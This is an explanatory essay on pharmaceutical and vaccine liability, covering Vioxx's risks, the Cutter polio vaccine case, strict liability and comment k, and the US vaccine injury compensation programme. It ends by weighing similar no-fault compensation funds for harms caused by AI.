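### Can heart attacks be set against bleeding ulcers?

Putting the main results on one scale makes it easier to judge whether the benefit justified the risk. The stomach rates below come from Bombardier and colleagues and the clot rates from Bresalier and colleagues. The heart attack rates in VIGOR are rough calculations based on 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib, including the three missing cases, and 4 on naproxen, with about 2,700 patient-years in each group.

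| Harm | Trial and comparison | On rofecoxib, per 1,000 patient-years | On the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach events | VIGOR: 50 mg against naproxen | 21 | 45 | 24 fewer |
| Complicated stomach events | VIGOR: 50 mg against naproxen | 6 | 14 | 8 fewer |
| Heart attacks | VIGOR: 50 mg against naproxen | about 7 | about 1.5 | about 6 more |
| Confirmed clots | APPROVe: 25 mg against placebo | 15 | 7.8 | 7.2 more |

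Subtracting the 7.2 extra clots from the 8 complicated stomach events avoided doesn't show that the drug was roughly neutral, because the two figures come from different comparisons. The stomach figure compares rofecoxib with naproxen, while the clot figure compares it with taking nothing, and a patient who takes nothing also avoids stomach damage from a painkiller. Rofecoxib was worse than a placebo for both clots and the stomach, since APPROVe also found serious stomach side effects, as HCPLive reported.

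The trials also used different doses in different people. VIGOR enrolled patients with rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart trouble, and excluded anyone who needed aspirin. In APPROVe, about a fifth of patients took low-dose aspirin, which can injure the stomach. The 7.2 figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 12.5.

Subtracting harms from benefits is fairer within VIGOR, because the patients, dose and comparison drug are the same. Compared with naproxen, Vioxx prevented a perforation, obstruction or severe bleed in about 8 of every 1,000 people treated for a year and caused a heart attack in about 6. Somebody still has to decide how many bleeding ulcers are as bad as one heart attack. The death rates in VIGOR don't help much with that decision, because they were similar, at 0.5% on Vioxx and 0.4% on naproxen.

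Whether the risks were too great also depended on the patient. Vioxx offered a lot to a 50-year-old woman with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers, but very little to a diabetic smoker at low risk of ulcers. In APPROVe, the relative cardiovascular risk was highest among people with diabetes or existing heart disease, although there were too few of them to be sure. Merck advertised the drug on television to both kinds of patient, and spent over $300 million on advertising to the public.

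### A vote of 17 to 15

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers about the three COX-2 drugs approved in the United States. The risks were public by then, so the votes come close to testing whether the drugs were acceptable once their risks were disclosed. The advisers agreed unanimously that all three drugs raised the risk of heart trouble. They still voted 31 to 1 to keep celecoxib (Celebrex) on the market, 17 to 15 to allow the sale of rofecoxib (Vioxx), and 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep valdecoxib (Bextra) on the market.

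A week later the New York Times reported that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Without those ten, the vote on Vioxx would have been 14 to 8 against. Prescrire International (2005), a drug bulletin, called the committees biased and accused regulators of putting companies ahead of patients. The pattern is worrying, although it doesn't show why any one adviser voted as they did. An adviser paid by Pfizer, which made Celebrex and Bextra, might have had a reason to keep Vioxx off the market.

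Some advisers also gave reasons unrelated to Merck. Susan Manzi, a specialist in rheumatic disease, noted that Vioxx was the only one of the three drugs approved for arthritis in children and the only one shown to reduce serious stomach events. Patients allergic to sulfa drugs could also take it. Several advisers attached conditions to their votes in favour. Nissen would accept only a dose of 12.5 mg, half the dose tested in APPROVe, and others wanted doctors to prescribe Vioxx only when other painkillers had failed. A Canadian panel looked at similar evidence that summer and voted 12 to 1 to let the drug return.

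The FDA's own analysis, by Jenkins and Seligman, suggested that the heart risk might not be unique to Vioxx. They could not rank the three COX-2 inhibitors by heart risk, or show that the three together were riskier than older anti-inflammatory painkillers, which companies had sold for decades without long placebo-controlled trials. They therefore treated the danger as a possible "class effect" of all anti-inflammatory painkillers except aspirin, and recommended a boxed warning for every prescription version. Without that warning, a patient scared off Vioxx might have switched to diclofenac and been no safer.

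Prescrire International read the same evidence more grimly. In two trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer's disease, 41 of 1,069 patients on the drug died, against 23 of 1,074 on placebo. Jenkins and Seligman noted only that these trials had found no significant difference in cardiovascular events. Both findings can be true, but a drug for arthritis pain needs a strong justification when more people die on it than on placebo.

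Later research supported part of each view. A 2013 Lancet analysis of pooled results from more than 600 trials found that COX-2 drugs and high-dose diclofenac each raised the risk of major heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a third. For every 1,000 people who took one for a year, about three more had such an event, and one of the three died. High-dose naproxen did not clearly raise or lower the risk, which leaves little support for Merck's theory that naproxen protects the heart. In 2016 a trial called PRECISION compared celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen in 24,000 patients and found that, at moderate doses, celecoxib was no worse for the heart. The trial did not test Vioxx, and about two thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which would tend to make any difference between the drugs harder to detect.

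### Why Bextra left the market

Regulators can reject a product without accusing its maker of concealment, as they did with Pfizer's drug Bextra. Its label already carried a boxed warning about rare and sometimes fatal skin reactions, and the FDA had received reports of seven deaths. The reactions were unpredictable, occurring in people with and without allergies and after short or long courses, so doctors could not avoid them by choosing patients carefully.

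Jenkins and Seligman considered letting informed patients choose whether to take Bextra, as the rheumatologists on the advisory panel wanted. They rejected the idea because more than 20 similar painkillers were on sale and nobody had shown that Bextra did anything better than the others. They did not think the heart risk alone justified withdrawal, since Bextra's might be no worse than its rivals'. In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug because of its balance of benefits and risks, which more candour from Pfizer would not have changed.

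The case for Vioxx was stronger, because it had a proven advantage over at least one rival. If Merck had told doctors plainly in 2000 that Vioxx patients had suffered four or five times as many heart attacks, and that the drug might be to blame, many people with weak hearts would have taken something else. Some patients with bad stomachs would reasonably have stayed on it. The most serious charges against Merck are therefore that it kept information from doctors and patients, and that it failed to run a trial that could have shown sooner whether Vioxx caused the heart attacks. But even with full disclosure, 50 mg a day would not have been a sensible choice for most people with arthritis.

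### The settlement and the guilty plea

Neither of Merck's two largest payments over Vioxx was a penalty for a cover-up, though both are easily mistaken for one. In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits from people who had suffered heart attacks or strokes, or from their families. Claimants had to prove the injury and that they had been taking the drug. Merck admitted no fault, and it had won most of the cases that went to trial.

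In 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay a criminal fine of about $322 million for promoting Vioxx as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use in 2002. It paid a further $628 million to settle civil claims. Some of those claims accused its representatives of misleading doctors about heart safety, but no court ruled on them.

### Attempts to bring rofecoxib back

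Merck never resumed sales. Jenkins and Seligman had said that the FDA would need a new application, and they wanted another public meeting because some advisers feared that Vioxx raised blood pressure and caused heart failure more often than similar drugs. In 2017, as the patent expired, a small company called Tremeau Pharmaceuticals began developing rofecoxib for joint damage caused by haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. The National Bleeding Disorders Foundation's *FDA Grants Orphan Drug Designation for Rofecoxib Pain Medication for Hemophilia Arthropathy* notes that doctors are often reluctant to give these patients ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers. Rofecoxib makes more sense for them than for almost anyone else because it does not affect platelets, which help blood to clot.

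Tremeau's version is easier to absorb than the old tablet, and Boice, Helm and colleagues found that a 17.5 mg dose delivers about as much of the drug to the body as the old 25 mg tablet, the dose used in APPROVe. The company's final-stage trial in haemophilia ended after enrolling two patients. According to its register entry, *Rofecoxib Efficacy and Safety Evaluation Trial in Hemophilic Arthropathy*, the reason was low enrolment, and safety played no part. Tremeau had also been planning trials in migraine, a far more common condition for which patients already have many other drugs.

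## Should a maker pay for harm when it was not careless?

Critics could point to things Grünenthal and Merck should have done differently, but that is harder with Cutter Laboratories, a drug company in Berkeley, California. In April 1955 Cutter sold a polio vaccine that contained live virus and gave children polio. A jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but still made it pay damages. American courts later exempted some drugs from liability without negligence if nobody knows how to remove their dangers, but the courts still disagree about which drugs qualify.

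### How live virus got into the vaccine

Jonas Salk grew polio virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde, according to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from an association of immunologists. The killed virus cannot cause polio, but the body still makes antibodies against it.

The formaldehyde had to reach every virus particle, but poor filtering had left bits of cell in the vaccine that shielded some of the virus. Salk realised this soon after the outbreak, the physician Offit (2005) explains in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*. Treanor (2006) reviews Offit's book on the subject in *The Cutter Incident* and blames a switch to glass filters, which had seemed a trivial change. He adds that one of the vaccine's three strains was extremely virulent, and that the tests for leftover live virus were not very sensitive.

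The vaccine had passed a large field trial in 1954, when it was checked much more closely. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes how the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each tested the trial vaccine. Of the first six lots, two failed the government's tests and another two failed the manufacturer's. The trial also used vaccine from only the two largest producers, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter had made some vaccine that passed the tests, but no child in the trial received it.

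When the results came out on 12 April 1955, the government licensed six manufacturers and released the first lots within days. It cleared most of these lots by reading the manufacturers' records, and finished its own cell-culture tests on only about half and monkey tests on six. Manufacturers had to submit records only for lots they wanted to sell, so officials learned nothing about the lots that companies had thrown away. Investigators later found that live virus had often survived the formaldehyde treatment that should have killed it. If officials had seen those failures, they would have had less faith in later tests that found no live virus.

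A clean test could prove little about whether a vaccine was free of live virus. Suppose each litre of vaccine contains one live particle, and a dose is one millilitre. A test on a tenth of a litre would miss the particle about 90% of the time, yet about 400 out of 400,000 doses would contain live virus.

In 1954 Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at the National Institutes of Health, found that some of Cutter's vaccine paralysed monkeys. Her superior did not pass the finding to the committee that advised on licensing.

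Fuller disclosure might therefore have prevented the outbreak, even though Cutter did not know the lots it sold were dangerous. An AI company that publishes test results only for the model it releases leaves out the same kind of evidence.

### More victims among contacts than among the vaccinated

Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, a day after officials learned of six cases. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases and 11 deaths. The government's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives a later, higher count.

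| Who caught polio | Count by October 1955 | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 94 |
| Their families | 105 | 126 |
| Other contacts | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 204 | 260 |

Offit puts the toll at 70,000 mild cases, 200 people severely and permanently paralysed, and 10 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* also gives 10 deaths, but 164 cases of severe paralysis. The figure for mild cases must be an estimate, because mild polio is easily mistaken for an ordinary fever.

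The vaccine almost certainly caused the paralysis. In 40 of the 61 vaccinated people who were paralysed, the paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection, as it does in most monkeys injected with live virus. Two lots used in Idaho had an unusually high rate of cases, with 67 from 44,000 injections.

Properly made polio vaccine was well worth having. Langmuir and colleagues report that in upstate New York that summer and autumn, paralytic polio struck 4 per 100,000 vaccinated children and 21 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. Cutter's vaccine led to 158 paralytic cases among the roughly 409,000 people vaccinated and their contacts, or 39 cases per 100,000 people vaccinated. The comparison is rough because the places and ages differ, but it suggests that Cutter's vaccine was more dangerous than no vaccine.

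### Why the court made Cutter pay

Anne Gottsdanker was paralysed ten days after her injection and lost most of the use of both legs. Her family and the family of James Phipps, a toddler with a disabled arm, sued Cutter. The trial began in November 1957 (Offit, 2006, *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*).

The jury considered negligence first and rejected it. Cutter's lawyers had shown that all five companies making the vaccine had struggled to kill the virus. Treanor adds that Cutter followed the available guidelines and released only lots that had passed the recommended tests. According to Time's *Cutter Verdict*, the Surgeon General had also found no sign that Cutter deliberately cut corners. The jury's finding is debatable, though, because the other companies had the same difficulty and their vaccine caused no known outbreak, apart from one suspicious lot made by Wyeth.

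The jury nevertheless held Cutter liable for breach of implied warranty, a promise that is legally part of a sale even if the seller never states it. Here the promise was that the vaccine was fit for use. The jury awarded the two children $139,000 and their parents $8,300.

Cutter appealed, arguing that it had sold nothing directly to the families. The California District Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960) by comparing the vaccine to food. In 1939 the state's courts had let a woman sue the maker of a sandwich that her husband had bought. The judges applied the same rule to the vaccine because it was also made to enter the body. If anything, they thought an injection was more dangerous than food, because the digestive system can reject some poisons. It did not matter that a doctor had supplied the vaccine, because Cutter had made it for the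 patient.

Cutter also argued that its printed directions replaced any implied promise. But the directions told doctors that formaldehyde had inactivated the virus, which supported the families' case.

Finally, Cutter warned that strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The judges thought this might be a good argument if the vaccine had merely failed to prevent polio, but they gave it little weight because the vaccine had caused it. They said the legislature could exempt vaccines if necessary, as it had already done for blood. They upheld the awards without reviewing the finding on negligence.

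The ruling covered the people Cutter had meant to vaccinate but did not address their parents and siblings, who made up more than half of the cases. In a 1969 case about another polio vaccine, the California Court of Appeal treated strict liability, which does not depend on a sale, as having replaced the implied promise.

### Drugs that nobody can make safe

In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow. The section made sellers strictly liable for defective products that were unreasonably dangerous. Comment k, a note to the section, made an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products.

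Comment k, reproduced in LSU Law's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2002), uses the rabies vaccine of the time as its example. The vaccine often had severe side effects, but untreated rabies led to a dreadful and certain death, so selling the vaccine was justified. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning, so the maker is not strictly liable when the known risk causes harm.

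Cutter would have struggled to use this defence. Other companies could make Salk's vaccine without live virus, so Cutter's had not been properly prepared. Its lawyers might have tried another part of the comment, which covers new drugs when nobody can yet guarantee their safety, or even their purity.

The live oral polio vaccine that followed Salk's fits the exception better, because its weakened virus occasionally causes paralysis even when the maker does everything right. But the maker still has to warn people. LSU Law's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* describes a 1968 case in which a man caught polio after a mass vaccination campaign. Drug companies can normally leave warnings to the prescribing doctor, but the appeals court ruled that in this campaign the company itself had to make sure people learned of the risk.

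Courts have disagreed about whether every prescription drug qualifies for the exception. Joseph Page, a law professor, found the Institute's own debate too ambiguous to help. In *Generic Product Risks*, he argued for strict liability even when the danger comes from a product's design or nature.

California gave drug companies the most protection. In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), the California Supreme Court considered DES, a hormone given to pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. It ruled that prescription drug makers could not be strictly liable for a drug's design. Justice Stanley Mosk reasoned that the public needed new drugs to be developed, available and reasonably priced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Win Protection Against Lawsuits Over Defective Drugs*. A lawyer for one of the injured women called the decision "anti-consumer". Brodie, in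 *Products Liability*, objected that the court had turned comment k into blanket immunity for bad designs.

The immunity in Brown does not cover a company that made a drug incorrectly, so Cutter would probably still lose in California today. In 1996 the California Supreme Court confirmed that drug makers are also strictly liable if they fail to warn of a risk that scientists knew about or could reasonably have discovered.

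Other states judge each product separately. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that a drug is not unavoidably unsafe just because it is a drug. The majority found that Wyeth's whooping cough vaccine was unavoidably unsafe, but one judge disagreed. Nevada was less willing to protect companies. PastPaperHero's case summary *Allison v. Merck & Co* describes a family who said that a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had left their son blind and deaf. Merck relied on comment k, but Nevada's highest court let the son's strict liability claim go ahead.

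Comment k does not excuse negligence. In the Idaho Supreme Court's *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), the jury had rejected strict liability for a vaccine that paralysed a child but found the company negligent, the reverse of the Cutter verdict.

### Does strict liability make products safer or scarcer?

Strict liability moves the cost of an injury from the victim to the company, which can insure itself and add the cost to its prices. The two families in the Cutter case won an average of about $74,000 each. If all 158 people with paralytic polio had received that much, the total would have been about $11.6 million. That is just over $2 for each of the nearly 5.4 million people who had received any company's vaccine by then, but $28 for each of Cutter's own customers, and it would have matched Cutter's entire sales for the year. Sharing the cost therefore works much better if companies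 have insurance or pay into a common fund.

The other argument for strict liability is that it rewards safety research. A company liable only for negligence can stop researching safety once it has done what a court would call reasonable. In 1955 that meant following government guidelines that turned out to be inadequate. A company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to check whether the guidelines work.

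Offit thinks the ruling did more harm than good, because it made vaccines an unattractive business. Twenty-six American companies made five vaccines in 1957. By 1980, 17 companies made eight, and by 2004 four big companies made twelve. Offit attributes some of the decline in companies to mergers, but most of it to companies giving up vaccines. Shortages followed, and he describes a 16-month-old boy in Philadelphia who died of pneumonia in 2004 after a shortage had kept him from getting all his doses of a vaccine that only one company made.

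These numbers do not show how much of the decline was due to liability. The number of companies kept falling after Congress restricted vaccine lawsuits in 1986, although Offit replies that many had already left for good. Treanor agrees that liability contributed, but also points to market economics and government funding. Cutter's own sales rose from about $11.5 million in 1955 to nearly $30 million in 1962.

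Offit's argument is strongest for products whose makers receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a vaccine prevents $100 million of illness a year, causes $5 million of injuries and earns its maker $3 million. The vaccine makes society much better off, but a maker that had to pay for all the injuries would lose $2 million a year. The maker could raise the price, but buyers might refuse to pay more if, as Offit says, society undervalues prevention.

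Offit also complains that juries get the science wrong, for instance by blaming a morning sickness drug, Bendectin, for birth defects. That is a good reason to have experts decide what caused an injury. The complaint matters less in a case like Cutter's, where the cause was clear.

Making Cutter pay was fair because its vaccine was not what the company said it was, and no parent could have checked. The argument for making a company pay is weaker when it makes a vaccine correctly and warns of a rare side effect that nobody can prevent. But the injured child needs just as much care, so if the company doesn't pay for it, somebody else would have to.

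### AI harm that care could not have prevented

If an AI company follows every accepted safety practice and its model still causes harm that no known test would have predicted, the victim would probably get nothing under negligence law. Strict liability would give the company a reason to look beyond accepted practice, which is valuable when tests are as immature as those for polio vaccine were in 1955.

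The company might reply that its model, like the rabies vaccine, is unavoidably unsafe, since nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably harmless. The comparison is weaker when the model helps one person and injures a stranger, because a warning to the user does not protect the stranger. The rabies vaccine endangered the same patient it was meant to save, and a doctor could warn him. The families who caught polio from vaccinated children were in a position similar to the stranger's.

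Strict liability also gives companies little extra reason to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion would go bankrupt whether it caused $100 billion of harm or $1 trillion, and no one could sue it if it caused human extinction.

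## How does no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries work, and could it work for AI?

When a properly made vaccine injures someone in the United States, that person can usually claim from a public fund without proving fault. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up this programme and, in exchange, protects vaccine makers from most lawsuits. The programme has helped keep companies in the market and has paid billions of dollars to injured people, but it is slow and gives makers less financial reason to design safer vaccines. A similar fund could compensate people for some ordinary AI injuries, such as a tumour missed on a scan, but it could not cover the losses from a catastrophe.

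### Why Congress moved vaccine injuries out of the courts

The lawsuits that led to the Act concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Many parents believed the vaccine had damaged their children's brains. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from a health policy research group, attributes some of the alarm to sensational television programmes. The Supreme Court later counted nine lawsuits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Companies that stayed in the vaccine market raised their prices.

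Congress had faced a smaller version of this problem in 1976, when insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine. The government took over the liability, and by 1985 it had paid $90 million to people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after the injection.

Germany had reached a similar policy mainly through an argument about fairness. *Comparing No-Fault Compensation Systems for Vaccine Injury* (Fairgrieve, Borghetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1953 ruling by West Germany's Federal Supreme Court that the state owed compensation to people injured by compulsory smallpox vaccination, because they had made a sacrifice for the common good. By 2021, 43 countries had no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries, up from 25 in 2018.

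### How a claim works

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the US health department, helps to run the American programme. Vaccine makers fund it through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (HRSA, 2025), so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25.

An injured person, or a parent, files a petition against the health secretary in the US Court of Federal Claims. HRSA staff review the medical records, and lawyers from the Justice Department then tell the court whether the government accepts the claim. If it doesn't, one of eight special masters decides the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Special masters work much like judges, but they hear only vaccine claims and have no jury.

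The hardest thing to prove is usually that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme makes this easier with the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists 14 kinds of injury across 16 types of vaccine, with a time limit for each. For example, the Table links flu vaccines to Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins 3 to 42 days after the injection. A woman who develops the syndrome on day 20 doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The government must pay her unless it shows that something else was the more likely cause.

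If she falls ill on day 60, or with an illness the Table does not list, she has to prove causation herself. She needs a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause her illness, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and suitable timing. She still doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

Awards for medical care and lost earnings have no upper limit. Congress capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has never raised the cap, so inflation has removed about two thirds of its value. The family of someone who dies receives $250,000. The special masters cannot award punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant. The fund usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, and the lawyer may not charge the client anything more.

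A petitioner who accepts the decision gives up the right to sue. Petitioners can sue the maker if they reject the decision, or if they withdraw because the special master has not ruled within 240 days, but the Act limits what a court can hold the maker liable for.

### Can a family sue over a vaccine's design?

In 1992, six-month-old Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP injection. A month before her parents filed their petition, the health department removed her condition, residual seizure disorder, from the Table's entry for DTP. A special master rejected the claim. Her parents then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle's vaccine business, and argued that the company should have used a safer design.

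The Supreme Court decided the case, Bruesewitz v. Wyeth, in 2011 by interpreting one sentence of the Act. That sentence protects a maker from paying for "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper directions and warnings. Congress took the idea from comment k, the legal exception for drugs that nobody can make safe.

The Supreme Court ruled six to two for Wyeth, in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. He reasoned that the sentence lists two precautions, proper preparation and proper warnings, and omits design. If a maker takes both, any remaining side effects count as unavoidable. A lawyer can nearly always imagine a different vaccine that would have spared the child, so the family's reading would protect almost no maker. Scalia also saw the Act as a bargain in which makers fund quick compensation and in return escape costly lawsuits.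 He thought Congress had left vaccine design to the FDA and other federal agencies.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the majority had ignored a condition in the law. Congress wrote that makers escape liability *if* the side effects were unavoidable, so in her view a maker should have to show that no feasible safer design existed. She warned of a "regulatory vacuum", because the FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective but does not make companies replace it when scientific advances make a better one possible.

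Scalia's reading better fits the Act's purpose, since jury trials over design would have brought back much of the uncertainty that drove companies away. But Sotomayor was right that companies lost an incentive to design safer vaccines, and the tax does not replace it. Suppose two companies each sell 10 million doses of a vaccine against the same disease, and one vaccine seriously injures 20 people while the other injures 10. Each company pays $7.5 million in tax. If an average injury costs the fund $500,000, the safer design saves the fund $5 million, but the company that developed it pays the same tax as its competitor.

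Vaccine makers still have reasons to be careful. Doctors can switch to a rival's product, and the FDA can withdraw approval. Companies also remain liable for badly made batches, so Cutter's victims could still sue today after going through the programme. In the 1990s, American companies replaced the old pertussis vaccine with a gentler one even though the Act already protected them, but they could not yet be sure how far that protection went.

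### Who receives the money?

By 1 August 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had accepted 13,310, dismissed 13,360 and paid out $5.67 billion, including $650 million to lawyers. Companies distributed 5.65 billion doses from 2006 to 2024, and the programme had compensated 11,050 of the petitions filed in those years, or about two for every million doses.

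Congress designed the programme for children, but most claimants are now adults. Adults accounted for 94% of petitions filed between June 2024 and November 2025 (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). Three quarters of the awards in HRSA's 2006–2024 figures involved flu vaccines. Many recent claims are for shoulder injuries caused by a badly placed needle, which the health department added to the Table in 2017. These injuries cost less to compensate than lifelong brain damage, so the average award fell from about $780,000 in fiscal 1998 to about $138,000 in fiscal 2025.

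None of these figures measures how many people vaccines have injured. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine was responsible. The government may settle because a trial would cost more or because it might lose.

Ridgway (1999), in *No-fault vaccine insurance*, studied 786 contested claims from the programme's first eight years, most of them about pertussis vaccines. He found that the programme had protected the makers by paying for injuries that scientists did not recognise as effects of the vaccine. A claimant's chances also depended on the choice of lawyer and expert witnesses, and on which special master heard the case. Yet vaccine supply and childhood vaccination rates improved over the same years. Those improvements may have justified overpaying some families, but the payments also risked persuading the public that the vaccine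 was more dangerous than it was.

The special masters were stricter about autism. Thousands of families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and after long hearings the special masters found no credible evidence that they had. The programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal 2011 and 2012, many of them from these families. Offit complained that juries get the science wrong. In this case, a specialist court rejected a popular theory that a jury might have accepted.

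### Why claims take years

Congress wanted each claim decided within 240 days, but HRSA now puts the average at two to three years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, or over 400 for each of the eight special masters, and the law does not allow the court to appoint more.

Slow decisions also push claims back into the courts that the Act was meant to relieve. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Most went through the programme first, but some treated it as a formality. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes one lawyer who filed about 320 petitions and then withdrew them so that his clients could sue. At least one petitioner said her lawyer had urged her to leave the programme although she wanted to stay.

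The programme still gets a larger share of the money to victims than lawsuits do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay in ordinary injury cases, and 85% in the vaccine programme. According to HRSA's figures, petitioners have received 89% of all payments since 1989, but only 69% in fiscal 2025, when lawyers received the rest. Smaller awards probably explain much of the change, because even a claim for a sore shoulder can take a lot of legal work.

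### The fight over the programme in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in 2025 that the programme had descended into "inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption" and promised to overhaul it. KFF notes that he offered no evidence. The backlog is evidence of inefficiency, but not of favouritism or corruption.

In January 2026 Kennedy's department stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. He said doctors who departed from the new schedule would lose their legal protection. A federal court suspended the schedule in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) points out that legal protection depends on the Table, which the department had not changed. It is unclear whether a health secretary can remove a vaccine from the Table.

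The health secretary can add injuries to the Table after expert review and public comment. Lawyers for petitioners have asked Kennedy to do so and threatened to sue if he refuses. In October 2026 he opened a federal clinic to treat and study people who report health problems after vaccination, according to the Reuters report *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* in The Jerusalem Post. If research there found real side effects, adding them to the Table would help the people who suffer them. But adding a common condition that vaccines do not cause could exhaust the fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for about 9,300 awards of $500,000.

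Members of Congress have proposed two very different reforms. Representative Paul Gosar introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2025, and a Senate bill with the same name followed in February 2026. The Senate bill would let injured people sue makers whether or not they had gone through the programme, according to BillTrack50's *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2026). The Republican Liberty Caucus, which supports both bills, says they would restore a choice Congress took away in 1986. In Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*, the lawyer Aaron Siri asked why safe vaccines should need immunity. One answer is that DTP makers left the market because of lawsuits, and a company can go bankrupt defending a safe product. Richard Hughes, a lawyer and former Moderna executive, told Bloomberg Government that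 the liability shield keeps makers and doctors from constantly being in court.

The other reform would keep the liability shield and repair the programme. In July 2026 the Democrat Lloyd Doggett and the Republican Lloyd Smucker introduced a bill to require at least ten special masters, raise the caps on compensation and the tax on vaccines, and give people five years to file instead of three. It would also cover COVID-19 vaccines, which fall under a separate emergency scheme. *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, 2026) argues that prompt payment would strengthen confidence in vaccines. The bill addresses the programme's proven faults but would not strengthen the makers' weak incentive to improve their designs.

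### Proposals to copy the programme for AI

The first proposals concerned medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability (Part II)*, Thomas considered software that diagnoses skin cancer at least as well as specialists do. The software will still sometimes be wrong, and a company that had to pay for every mistake might not sell it, even if patients were better off with it. Thomas suggested collecting a small charge each time a doctor uses such software and putting the money into a fund for injured patients.

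Sie makes a similar proposal in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, but starts from the theory that injury law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account. On this theory, if the doctor and the software company both did their duty, nobody wronged the patient, and a court should not make either of them pay. The patient is still injured, so Sie would have a no-fault programme compensate her.

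Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund, modelled on the vaccine programmes, for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a government lets companies test new technology under supervision and temporarily exempts them from some rules. The fund would pay when a company obeyed every condition of the test and still hurt someone. The case for public money is unusually good here because the state approved the experiment.

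The case for no-fault compensation is weaker for AI in general. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds wide academic support for it, since it is often hard to prove what an AI system caused or who was responsible. But far fewer scholars want the state to bear the whole cost, because the public would then pay for the injuries while the companies kept the profits. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) warns that no-fault insurance makes companies careless when it replaces the courts. It also describes funds that work alongside the courts, such as the one for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

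An AI fund could likewise preserve the right to sue. Congress shielded vaccine makers because they were abandoning products the country needed, but AI companies show no sign of leaving the market and are seeking investment to expand. The levy could also rise with each company's record of injuries, which would give companies an incentive to improve safety that the flat vaccine tax does not provide.

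### Which AI injuries would fit?

An injury table needs many similar cases. Researchers can compare people who had a flu vaccine with people who did not, and see whether an illness is more common among the vaccinated in the following weeks. Software that reads scans might produce comparable evidence, because hospitals keep the image, the software's answer and the patient's later diagnosis. A table could cover patients if the software missed a visible tumour that another doctor found within a year. But the software did not cause the cancer, so the fund would have to estimate how much harm the delay did. Thomas also concedes that the table would need frequent revision as the software changed, whereas a vaccine stays much the same for years. The officials revising it would face the kind of pressure that petitioners' lawyers now put on Kennedy.

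Victims also have to know what injured them. A vaccinated person has a record of the product and the date, but a man who loses his savings to a caller using his daughter's cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it. A fund financed by the whole industry could still pay him, but careful companies would then pay for harm done by careless ones. The fund would also need a way to distinguish AI fraud from other fraud.

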